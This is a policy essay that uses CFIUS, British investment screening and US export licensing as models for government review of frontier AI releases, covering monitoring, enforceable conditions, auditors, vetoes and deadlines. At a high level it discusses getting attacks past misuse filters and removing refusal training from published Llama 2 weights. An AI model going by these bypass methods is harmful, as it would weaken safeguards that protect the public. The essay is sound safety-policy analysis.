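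After the parties sign, the Treasury and at least one other agency monitor the agreement. *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, examined 19 agreements. Seventeen required the company to appoint suitable people, such as a security officer, to oversee compliance. Sixteen gave officials the right to enter premises and inspect records, and eight required an outside auditor or monitor. An auditor checks whether the company kept the terms over some past period, while a monitor works alongside the company and reports as events happen. The company pays for both, but officials can reject its candidate.

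Officials also visit companies to interview staff and test access controls, and they bring specialists such as Navy engineers. When they find a violation, they usually start by agreeing a plan with the company to fix it. For a minor first offence, they may send a formal letter that counts against the company if it offends again. For serious violations, CFIUS can impose a fine, and in some circumstances it can withdraw the safe harbour and reopen the deal.

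Agreements generally have no end date. The law requires the Treasury and the lead agency to end those that no longer serve a purpose, but GAO found that the committee had no common procedure for doing so. GAO later reported that by February 2025 the committee had agreed to review each agreement every two years for possible termination.

### What the enforcement record shows

CFIUS attached conditions to 25 notices filed in 2025, about 12% of the total. Some of these conditions were temporary or applied to deals the parties were abandoning, and only 15 notices ended in clearance with an agreement. At the end of the year, the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, down from 242 a year earlier, according to Pillsbury. The table combines CFIUS's figures with figures for earlier years from Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) and MLex (2026), a regulatory news service.

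| Year | Notices cleared with mitigation | Agreements ended | Published penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41 (14%) | 16 | None |
| 2023 | 35 (15%) | 15 | 3, totalling $1.29 million |
| 2024 | 16 (8%) | 25 | 4, totalling $87.75 million |
| 2025 | 15 (7%) | 23 | None |

Pillsbury cautions that CFIUS may have imposed penalties in 2025 without disclosing them. The committee has published nine penalties since 2018, totaling about $91 million, including a single $60 million fine on the phone company T-Mobile.

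T-Mobile signed its agreement in 2018 to win clearance for a merger with its rival Sprint that would leave the combined company under German control. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not report some incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's investigation. It concluded that the violations harmed national security. T-Mobile said technical problems affected a few requests for information from law enforcement agencies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). The committee, which is usually secretive, named the company. The publicity may have mattered more than the $60 million fine, which was less than 0.1% of T-Mobile's annual revenue and came three years after the last violation.

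A smaller case is closer to what could go wrong at an AI company. One firm's majority shareholders had all its independent directors removed, which left it without the security director and board committee that were supposed to oversee its agreement with CFIUS. CFIUS settled the case for $8.5 million. An AI developer could similarly keep its promises about its safety team for a time and then dissolve the team.

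GAO found that the monitoring agencies had too few staff. Active agreements had grown from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022. The Defense Department wanted each officer to handle about 15 agreements, but each had about 27. Treasury officials thought they should generally visit a company at least once a year, but they visited many only once every three years. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead on agreements in its own field because it lacked the staff. Fines required the consent of every committee member, and officials spent months negotiating with one another because the committee had no written process for obtaining that consent. In April 2025 the Treasury still had only a draft of such a process.

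A reviewer of AI models would face the same problem. Each conditional clearance takes a few weeks to grant but creates work for as long as the conditions last. If officials use conditions to avoid hard decisions, they will eventually have more conditions than their inspectors can check.

### TikTok and the limits of monitoring

In its best-known negotiation, CFIUS failed to reach an agreement. The Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, in 2017 without filing with CFIUS, and later merged it into TikTok. CFIUS opened a review in 2019. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance went to court, and the two sides returned to negotiating.

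Two years later ByteDance offered a draft agreement of about 90 pages. A separate American subsidiary with government-approved directors would control US users' data. Oracle, an American software company, would store the data and inspect the app's source code. Officials could shut the app down in the United States for certain violations.

American officials decided that they could not police the conditions proposed for TikTok. The Justice Department later told a federal appeals court that the app had some two billion lines of source code and that Oracle expected to take three years to review them. ByteDance's engineers would have kept changing the code during the review. The officials also did not trust ByteDance to comply. Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring a sale or a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A year later, a new joint venture took over TikTok's American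 business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%.

ByteDance reasonably complained that it had spent heavily building the system before the government rejected it. But the officials were right to ask whether anyone could check the company's promises. Inspection would work even less well for an AI model, because its weights are far harder to interpret than source code. Conditions for a model should therefore depend on its behaviour in tests and on records of who used it.

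### The 2025 policy against open-ended agreements

The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (February 2025) said the government would stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements for investments from adversary countries. Under the policy, agreements should generally consist of concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time. The administration has not applied this preference everywhere. Four months later, its agreement over Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel gave the government a lasting say in the American company.

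The policy's effect is hard to see in the figures so far. CFIUS made 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024, but MLex calculates that 2024 was unusual and that the other four recent years averaged 39. The committee ended slightly fewer agreements in 2025 than in 2024. The share of notices cleared with mitigation had already fallen by about half before the policy existed, and Dechert finds no proof that the policy caused the further decline.

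The policy addresses a real problem, because companies can go on paying for monitors after a risk has passed. But some duties have no natural end. The radar company can move its designs to a separate network by June, but it must then keep the buyer's engineers off that network for as long as the buyer owns the company. Similarly, an AI developer can install a misuse filter by a set date, but it must keep the filter on for it to protect anyone.

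For AI models, a better approach is to give each restriction an expiry date, which officials can extend if they show that the risk remains. Competitors catch up quickly, and a restriction on one model achieves little once customers can get the same ability elsewhere.

### British orders and American export licences

Britain uses conditions more often than prohibitions. According to the law firm Katten, the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and called in 60 deals for full assessment. It made nine final orders, eight of which let the deal go ahead on conditions. Typical conditions required the buyer to keep certain work and supplies in Britain, protect information, or refrain from transferring intellectual property. The government imposed no fines and concluded no prosecutions that year. As with CFIUS in 2025, outsiders cannot tell whether this is because companies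 complied or because officials missed violations.

The British system is more open in that the government must publish a notice whenever it makes a final order (*Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act*, 2022). An AI reviewer could do the same while keeping its test questions secret. Customers would then know what limits applied to a model, and rival developers would know what to expect.

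Unlike most CFIUS agreements, export licences have a fixed term. BIS normally grants them for four years, and the conditions expire unless the exporter applies again. To check whether buyers keep to the terms, BIS relies partly on end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer before or after shipment. They might confirm that a machine tool licensed for a car factory is there and not in a missile plant.

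BIS made more than 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal 2023. It receives roughly 40,000 licence applications a year, or about 27 for every check, though some checks concern goods that needed no licence. It has lacked the money to do enough checks, even in countries known for passing American chips on to Russia. Growing duties are part of the reason, since GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on its end-use checks, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

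Checks find many problems when officials choose their targets well. In the State Department's similar programme for weapons exports, slightly under a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Penalties for breaking export rules are also much larger than CFIUS's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* puts civil and criminal penalties for 2025 at about $324 million in total.

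BIS can also restrict exports to buyers it cannot check. Under a policy announced in October 2022, if a foreign government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a list of companies it has been unable to verify, which makes exports to that buyer harder. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to a list with much stricter licensing. An AI reviewer should adopt the same principle. If a developer prevents officials from testing a model, the model's clearance should lapse after a fixed period, even if no one has proved a violation.

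### Six conditions for a hosted model

A model that runs on its developer's computers is in some ways easier to monitor than a factory. Officials can open an account and test the model remotely at any time, without telling the developer. CFIUS would need a site visit to learn as much about a company's separate network.

Release to vetted users is the simplest condition to check, because officials can compare the developer's list of active accounts with the list they approved. Everyone else has to wait, which most hurts small companies and foreign hospitals that officials have never heard of. The condition fails if an approved organisation shares its login or has it stolen. It also fails if nobody has decided who may add names to the list, as happened with Mythos. Without an end date, a short preview can become a permanent privilege for large companies.

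Identity checks matter more once a model goes on general sale. Officials can test them by trying to open accounts with false documents and counting how many succeed. The checks require users to give up some privacy, and people without standard documents may lose access. A determined foreign agency can still hire someone with a real passport or buy access through a reseller. It therefore makes sense to require strong proof of identity only for the most dangerous functions, and to let people write essays or plan holidays without it.

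Logging lets investigators reconstruct what a suspicious customer did. Officials can verify that a developer keeps logs by making a set of unusual requests and asking for the records a month later. A thief or a curious employee could read the sensitive conversations in storage, so the developer should delete them after a fixed time. Logs don't prevent misuse by themselves. An attacker can spread a project across twenty accounts so that each looks harmless, and the developer won't detect it unless someone looks for links between the accounts.

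The reviewer can test misuse filters by running a secret set of dangerous requests against the public product. If 300 varied attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, because the upper limit with 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. This assumes that the 300 attacks resemble what real attackers will try, which is doubtful because attackers adapt. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so the developer also has to detect repeated attempts and suspend the account. False alarms hurt users by blocking harmless work, so the reviewer should measure them too.

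A repair deadline limits how long a filter stays vulnerable after someone defeats it. If the deadline is too short, like the 90 minutes officials gave Anthropic in June, the developer will probably block far too much or switch the product off. If the time is counted only from when the developer confirms the problem, the developer has a reason to confirm it slowly. A sensible rule would allow a day or two for a temporary block and a few weeks for a proper repair. Officials can check the repair by trying the same method again with some variations, since a careless fix may block only the exact wording in the report.

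Re-testing after updates ensures that the clearance still applies to the model customers use. A developer can give officials a digital fingerprint of the reviewed weights, and an inspector can compare it with the fingerprint of the weights on the developer's servers. The two will differ if anyone has altered the weights. This check doesn't detect new tools or looser filters around the model, so officials also need a record of those changes and should repeat some tests without warning. Re-testing makes users wait longer for improvements, though developers can deploy tighter safeguards immediately and have them tested afterwards.

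### Writing a condition that officials can check

Anthropic's June commitments included quick investigation of serious bypasses, but a promise to act quickly is difficult to enforce. A vague condition on hacking might read:

> The developer shall maintain robust safeguards against the use of the model in cyberattacks and shall promptly address any weakness in them.

Almost any developer could claim to have complied, and almost any official could claim that it had not. A version that officials could check might read:

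> Until 30 June 2027, the developer must keep filters on the public version of the model that block at least 990 of the 1,000 cyberattack requests in the reviewer's secret test and no more than 50 of its 1,000 harmless coding requests. The reviewer may run the test any day without notice. If the reviewer sends the developer a method that gets 5 or more of 20 cyberattack requests past the filters, the developer must block that method within 48 hours, switching off the affected feature if necessary, and pass the full test again within 14 days. The developer must pay $500,000 for each day it misses either deadline, and after seven such days the reviewer may limit the model to approved organisations.

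The numbers are illustrative, and officials would have to set the real ones from trial runs. The limit on blocked harmless requests stops the developer from passing by blocking everything. The deadline runs from the day the reviewer sends its report, so the developer gains no time by disputing how serious the flaw is. The final remedy is limited to the danger, because it would end public access to the model but let vetted defenders keep using it.

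If a condition specifies a precise test, a developer may train its filters to pass that test and ignore a danger it leaves out. The reviewer should change the test questions regularly and add a general duty to report any serious danger the developer discovers. That duty would be harder to enforce, but it would cover dangers nobody anticipated. Someone also has to check compliance, even when a condition is clear. CFIUS fined one company $990,000 because it had twice failed to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website, where anyone could have checked for it.

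### Can outside auditors do the monitoring?

Outside auditors appeal to a government that cannot hire enough specialists, because they often have technical skills that officials lack and the company pays them. CFIUS makes this arrangement safer by approving the auditors. It also expects the security officers and directors whom companies appoint under its agreements to meet officials without anyone else from the company present. Even so, Treasury officials told GAO that one reason for hiring more staff was to rely less on outside monitors.

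The American government is now trying voluntary AI audits. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord with four commitments but no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

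The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. This could be useful if they help to write better standards. But each company will set its own, and the listed commitments leave open when the auditors must finish, what they may see, who will read their findings and what happens if the findings are bad. The accord is a reasonable way to get auditors into six companies quickly, but it does not yet give officials a condition they can enforce.

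California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given developers a stronger reason to take part. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued over personal injury or property damage, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence. The certifiers would have had to report each year, withdraw certificates from products that no longer met their requirements, and stay independent of the industry or risk losing their designation.

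Supporters of this approach hope that competing private bodies will improve their tests faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. But developers would choose their certifier and would naturally prefer a lenient one. A certificate would be most valuable to a developer when the certifier had made a mistake, because it could make it much harder for an injured person to win compensation. The attorney general could remove a bad certifier, but identifying one would require much of the expertise the state had hoped to avoid hiring.

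There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where companies normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The effect might be smaller for AI audits, which involve more judgement than measuring pollution. But a reviewer could copy the whole arrangement by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a fee on all developers and repeating a sample of their tests.

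### Why conditions hardly bind published weights

A condition works only while someone can carry it out. Once other people run copies of a model, its developer cannot check their identities, log their requests or repair a filter on their machines. Many filters are separate programs that a person who downloads the model can leave out.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection once its weights are published. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's published Llama 2 models for less than $200. Licence terms give even less protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off.

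Only conditions that the developer meets before publishing the weights can still work. The developer could remove detailed material on dangerous viruses from the training data. It could also offer the model as a hosted service for three months while software companies use it to find and patch flaws. Officials could verify both steps before anyone downloads the weights, though researchers and small companies that need them would have to wait.

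The tests before publication should also assume that someone will remove every safeguard. Officials would ask specialists to remove the model's refusals, retrain it for hacking or biology, and measure what it can then do. If that version is too dangerous to release publicly, no later condition will make publication safe, and the reviewer can prevent publication only if it has the power to refuse.

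## Keeping the power to block

The reviewer needs the power to block a release when no condition would make it safe. Governments already hold this power over foreign investments and exports, and they seldom use it formally. Official counts don't capture much of its effect, so rare formal use isn't a good reason to leave the power out of an AI law.

### How often officials refuse

Presidents have issued 11 orders under the 1988 law on foreign takeovers to block or undo deals that CFIUS took up by the end of 2025, compared with roughly 5,000 notices filed. The first, in 1990, made a Chinese state company sell an aircraft-parts maker in Washington state, and the second came 22 years later. The pace has since picked up, with CFIUS reporting nine presidential decisions on notices filed from 2016 to 2025, four of them in the last two years.

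Nine of the 11 buyers had Chinese owners. The exceptions were Broadcom, then based in Singapore, and Japan's Nippon Steel. President Biden blocked Nippon's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it on conditions five months later.

Since the National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022, British ministers have blocked four deals and ordered three buyers to sell after their deals had completed. They received about 4,500 notifications in that time. In the year to March 2026 they blocked one deal, and Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that 98.9% of deals that year went ahead without intervention. Final orders of all kinds fell from 17 to nine, which Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) says may mean the government is becoming more selective.

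Export officials refuse applications more often. The last full breakdown of their decisions is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2023 Annual Report*. The bureau's report for 2025 gives a total of about 30,500 applications but doesn't divide them into approvals and denials.

| System and period | Cases | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS, 1988–2025 | About 5,000 notices | 11 presidential orders | 0.2% |
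| CFIUS, 2016–2025 | 2,263 notices | 9 presidential orders | 0.4% |
| Britain, January 2022 to March 2026 | About 4,500 notifications | 7 blocks and forced sales | 0.2% |
| Britain, year to March 2026 | 1,324 notifications | 1 block | 0.1% |
| BIS, fiscal 2023 | 37,943 applications | 580 denials | 1.5% |
| BIS, fiscal 2023, with returns | 37,943 applications | 5,578 denials and returns | 14.7% |

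The last two rows differ so much because BIS returned 4,998 applications without deciding them. Some of those sales needed no licence, so not all the returns were refusals, but leaving them out can be very misleading. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that BIS approved about 93% of applications for exports to China from 2018 to 2022 excluding returns, and 73% including them.

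An average refusal rate also hides how officials treat the riskiest cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence even for ordinary American goods. According to BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), officials denied, revoked or returned 33% of the 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese parties from 2018 to 2023. By value the share was 62%, or $545 billion of $880 billion, though exporters estimate these values in advance and often sell less. Policy then changed, and in the last three quarters of 2025 BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies, for unusual situations such as closing down operations in a sanctioned country. The refusal rate therefore depends heavily on who holds the power to block and what they want from it.

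### Deals that die without a refusal

Counting only presidential orders misses the deals that buyers give up during negotiations. Companies withdrew 555 of the 2,263 notices filed with CFIUS from 2016 to 2025, or about a quarter, though most withdrawals lead to a new filing. In 2025, presidential orders stopped two deals, and companies abandoned another seven over security terms. Of that year's 207 notices, 37 were second attempts at deals already filed that year, so these nine came from about 170 deals. A little over 5% of deals were therefore stopped on security grounds, compared with just over 1% if only presidential orders are counted. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) notes that abandonments over security rose in 2025.

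Many other cases never reach officials. CSET points out that applying for an export licence is slow and expensive, so companies rarely apply when they expect a denial. BIS makes the outcome easier to predict by publishing its licensing policy for each company on the Entity List. Delay can also have the same effect as a denial. In July 2026, a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely.

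The veto also gives companies a reason to accept conditions. ByteDance would hardly have drafted 90 pages of safeguards for a government that couldn't close its app. The buyers in the eight British deals that went ahead on conditions last year all knew that the minister could have stopped them, and they probably wouldn't have accepted the conditions otherwise.

A low refusal rate doesn't by itself prove that a veto deters anyone, because a reviewer that nobody feared would also refuse very few cases.

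Investment data offer some evidence of deterrence. Kilcrease reports that new Chinese direct investment in the United States fell about 99%, from $27 billion in 2016 to $294 million in 2021. Investment from the rest of the world recovered in 2021, so the pandemic can't explain all of the fall. But 2016 was an unusual peak, and Beijing began restricting money leaving China late that year. Chinese venture investors also remained active, leading funding rounds for American companies totaling about $20 billion between late 2018 and April 2023, though part of that money came from other investors.

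Serdar Dinc and Isil Erel studied deterrence more directly in a 2013 paper on government reactions to large merger attempts in the European Union between 1997 and 2006. They found that a government's open opposition to a foreign buyer made foreign companies less likely to bid for other firms in that country later. These governments were often protecting national champions, so the study measures the effect of hostility better than the effect of a careful security review.

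Officials can also deter more than they intend. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, in research for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls were more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The suppliers also lost about $130 billion in stock-market value. An AI veto could similarly deter one developer from publishing a dangerous model and another from publishing a harmless model that officials might mistake for a dangerous one, though nobody has measured either effect for AI.

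### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

In November 2017 Broadcom, a chipmaker with its legal home in Singapore and much of its management in California, offered about $105 billion for Qualcomm. Qualcomm is an American company whose chips and patents underlie much of mobile telephony. Its board rejected the offer, so Broadcom asked Qualcomm's shareholders to elect Broadcom's candidates to the board at a meeting on 6 March 2018. Broadcom was also moving its legal home to the United States, after which it could argue that it was no longer a foreign buyer and that CFIUS had no authority over the deal.

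Qualcomm itself asked CFIUS to examine the bid. Two days before the meeting, the committee ordered Qualcomm to postpone it for 30 days, and a Treasury official explained why in a letter that soon became public. His main worry was weaker research at Qualcomm, not espionage. Broadcom had arranged $106 billion in loans for the takeover and was known for cutting costs at companies it bought, so he expected it to cut Qualcomm's long-term research. He predicted that Qualcomm would then lose influence over the technical standards for 5G mobile networks and that China's Huawei would fill the gap. Broadcom promised to keep Qualcomm's 5G research going and to set up a $1.5 billion fund for training American engineers.

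President Trump prohibited the takeover on 12 March, before the shareholders had voted or the companies had agreed a deal. He also barred Broadcom's candidates from standing for the board. Broadcom withdrew its bid two days later and completed its move to the United States in April.

Eight years later, some of the officials' assumptions look sound. Qualcomm raised its yearly research spending from about $5.5 billion in 2017 to about $8.9 billion in 2024 and remained a leading supplier of 5G chips for phones. Broadcom later bought the software company VMware, where it cut staff and raised prices for many customers. Yet Broadcom also spent heavily on its own research and became one of the main designers of AI chips, which counts against the view that it underinvests in technology.

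The prediction about Huawei is harder to judge. Huawei lost much of its phone business, but mostly because American export controls cut off its supply of advanced chips from 2019 onward. Nobody can say how Qualcomm would have fared under Broadcom, because the order blocked the takeover.

The block was defensible given what officials knew, but their reasoning sets a risky precedent. They stopped a deal because of a chain of plausible but uncertain business predictions about a buyer they did not accuse of hostile intent. An AI reviewer who could refuse a model because its release might weaken national leadership in technology could refuse almost any model. A narrower law would require officials to name a dangerous ability, show it in tests and explain how the release would give it to people likely to misuse it.

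### When the same ability is available elsewhere

Since 1969 Congress has required export officials to consider whether buyers can get a product from another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that unilaterally restricting a product available elsewhere may have little strategic value and can weaken American industry. It has approved sales related to Huawei, including office furniture, exercise equipment and touchpad sensors.

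Commercial satellites show what happens when officials misjudge this. In 1999 the United States began controlling satellite exports as munitions, after investigators concluded that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. A European manufacturer responded by building satellites without American parts, and Chinese rockets launched them. American manufacturers lost market share, though people still argue about how much of the loss the controls caused. Congress allowed looser rules in 2013.

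Restrictions work better on products with few makers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. This slowed Chinese chipmakers but didn't stop them. In 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a fairly advanced chip that its Chinese supplier had made on older machines. Even with so few makers, the United States needs its allies' help, and the Bureau of Industry and Security complains that their controls on chipmaking equipment still don't match its own.

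Frontier AI is somewhere between these cases. A few American companies have the most capable models, but the best open-weight models are Chinese, and in late 2026 they are some months behind the American leaders. Early in the year, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Castro argues from this in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that a veto would burden American companies while determined attackers downloaded foreign models instead.

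He is right that an American veto cannot keep a capability out of the world for long. Even so, seven months is usually enough time to patch software against a model that can hack it, but not to develop and distribute most vaccines against a new pathogen.

The gap also depends on what American companies release. A foreign laboratory that can download an American model's weights can build on them straight away, and one with access to a hosted model can train its own model on that model's answers. The effect of a block might therefore last longer than the average gap suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

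An overall gap can also mislead in the other direction, because a model that is behind overall may have caught up in one skill. In June Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws that officials had been alarmed to see Fable 5 identify. Withholding Fable 5 could do little to stop an attacker who had Kimi from finding those flaws, even if Fable 5 was better at hacking in general.

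Before refusing a release, a reviewer can check whether a block would reduce the risk to the public. It should run the tests that the new model failed on the best models already available for download, with their safeguards removed. If one of them produces about the same results, a block would stop the developer's release but protect almost nobody. If none comes close, officials have a reason to block the release, and they should repeat the comparison every few months while the block lasts.

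Cooperation with other governments would make a block more useful. Kilcrease describes how American officials helped allies set up their own screening systems after realising that Chinese buyers turned away by CFIUS could look for similar technology in allied countries. For AI, the most important partner would be China, whose companies publish the strongest open models, but agreement with China would be much harder to reach than agreement with allies.

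### Blocking before release and withdrawing afterwards

Seven of the 11 presidential orders under the 1988 law undid purchases that had already closed. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American company that makes control-room displays, which Suirui had bought in 2020. A forced sale can prevent future access to technology but cannot take back what the buyer has already learned, and Suirui had had five years to study Jupiter's.

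Withdrawal works better for a hosted model, because the developer can end access within hours, as Anthropic did after the June letter. The EU's AI Act relies on such a power. Withdrawal disrupts customers, some of whom will have built products on the model. An attacker may also have already used the model to find flaws, and can keep those results after losing access.

Once a model's weights are published, a government can't reliably withdraw them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people kept sharing the files directly between computers. LLaMA was not dangerous by today's standards, but the same thing would happen with a model that was. A government could order popular websites to delete the files, which would stop some casual users but not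 a criminal group or foreign intelligence service that already had a copy. A security review is mainly meant to guard against groups like these.

Officials can therefore veto the release of model weights only before publication. The law would need to forbid publication while a review is open, with penalties large enough to deter developers from publishing first and arguing their case later.

A veto can apply to only some forms of release. Officials could forbid the developer to publish the weights but still let it sell access over the internet or give the model to vetted defenders. This would be a large loss for academics and small companies that want to alter the model or run it privately, but a much smaller one than a total ban. The refusal should therefore state which form of release it covers.

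Since thieves could still steal a model that officials have refused to release, officials should also check how well the company guards it.

### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer with a veto can err by clearing a harmful release or by blocking a safe one. Better tests reduce both errors, but with any given test, a reviewer who becomes stricter to avoid clearing harmful releases will block more safe ones.

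The second error can be common even when the tests are good, because most models aren't dangerous. Suppose officials review 20 models a year and one is too dangerous to publish. Their tests flag 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. In an average year they would correctly stop 0.9 models (1 × 0.9) and wrongly stop 1.9 (19 × 0.1), so about two-thirds of their refusals would be mistakes. Reducing false alarms to 2% while still catching 90% of dangerous models would lower that share to about 30%. Whether either result is acceptable depends on how much worse one error is than the other, but mistakes this frequent are a good reason to have different testers retest a flagged model before refusing it.

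Officials will usually find it easier to see that they have cleared a harmful model than that they have blocked a useful one. If criminals use a cleared model to shut down a hospital, there are victims and an investigation, and somebody will ask who approved the release. If officials block a safe model that would have found the flaw in the hospital's software first, the flaw remains, and the patients never learn that a refusal is part of the reason.

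Drug regulators have faced this imbalance for decades. Frances Kelsey, the official who kept thalidomide off the American market, received a medal from President Kennedy in 1962. Patients who died waiting for a drug that later proved safe are mostly anonymous. Castro rejects comparisons between AI models and drugs because he considers a model closer to software or speech. He has a point about the products, but an official who approves them faces much the same incentives in either case.

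The imbalance is weaker for AI for two reasons. A refused developer is rich and will complain loudly, as the industry did in June. Harm from a cleared model may also be hard to trace, since a hacked company often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. For cyberattacks, officials could miss much of the evidence of both errors.

Later evidence can sometimes show that a refusal was unnecessary. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text. The company released larger versions in stages and published the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI could not have gathered that evidence from the releases if it had refused permanently.

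Foreign models can provide similar evidence. When officials refuse a release, they should record which ability worried them, what harm they expected and how soon. If a foreign laboratory later publishes a model that does equally well on the same tests and no such harm follows within a year, the refusal was probably a mistake and the test too strict. Officials would have to allow for attacks that nobody detected and for flaws that defenders patched while the block was in force.

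## Setting the deadline and what silence means

A law on pre-deployment review has to set how long officials may take and what happens if they miss the deadline. Investment screening and export licensing both have a time limit for almost every step. Days in the table are calendar days unless marked as working days.

| System | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Declaration | 30 days |
| CFIUS | Review of a notice | 45 days |
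| CFIUS | Investigation | Up to 45 more days |
| CFIUS | Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days |
| CFIUS | President's decision | 15 days |
| Britain | Deciding whether to call in a notified deal | 30 working days |
| Britain | Assessment after call-in | 30 working days |
| Britain | Additional assessment | 45 working days |
| Britain | Further period | As agreed with the buyer |
| BIS licence | First check and referral | 9 days |
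| BIS licence | Recommendations from other departments | 30 days |
| BIS licence | Disputes, up to the President | About 51 days |
| BIS chip notification | Wait before export | 25 days |

A notice to CFIUS can therefore take 120 days from the start of the review to the President's decision. A British case can take 105 working days, or about five months, not counting any extra time the minister and the buyer agree on.

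Executive Order 12981, signed in 1995, set the schedule for export licences. If departments disagree about an application, the chair of the Operating Committee decides, on average within 14 days, according to BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a committee of senior appointees, which votes within 11 days. The next appeal, to a board under the Commerce Secretary, has the same time limits, and a dissenting department then has five days to go to the President. Together with the 39 days before the dispute stages, this adds up to 90 days (9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5). BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* gives officials the same 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, so one late step would put a case that goes through every appeal over the limit.

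### How long companies actually wait

CFIUS met its deadlines in 2025 but used nearly all the time they allowed. Declarations took 30.1 days on average against a limit of 30, and notices that closed in the review stage took 45.4 days against a limit of 45. The averages can exceed the limits because a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day. Within each stage, harmless deals apparently took about as long as difficult ones. A 30-day limit for AI models would probably produce 30-day reviews too, unless the law gave officials a reason to finish simple cases early.

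These averages leave out the days when a lapse in government funding stopped the clock. Three lapses affected cases filed in 2025, and together they paused the committee's deadlines for more than 120 days. The longest, from 14 February to 30 April 2026, affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, one of the committee's members, but it stopped the clock on every open case. A legislature could protect an AI reviewer from this by giving it funds that remain available for several years.

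Export licensing has slowed much more. The Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 38 days to process an application in 2023, 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. The bureau described the 2025 figure as expeditious because it was well below 90 days.

Exporters describe much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey from early 2026, 56% of companies reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found that some applications had been pending for one to two years. Both surveys probably overstate the typical delay. Trade associations with an interest in faster licensing distributed the CSIS questions, which drew only 31 substantive responses, mostly from large semiconductor companies.

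But the official average can be accurate and still hide the problem, because it covers only applications that BIS has processed. If an agency decides 90 easy applications in 40 days each and never decides 10 hard ones, it can report an average of 40 days. An AI reviewer should publish how long its open cases have been waiting as well as how long it took to close the others.

The backlog has more than one cause. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that BIS put applications on hold in February 2025. BIS then paused and resumed processing several times over the following months. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Licensing Has Almost Become Stagnant, Former Official Says* (2025), a former official blamed staff cuts. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in the July 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee released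 that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff.

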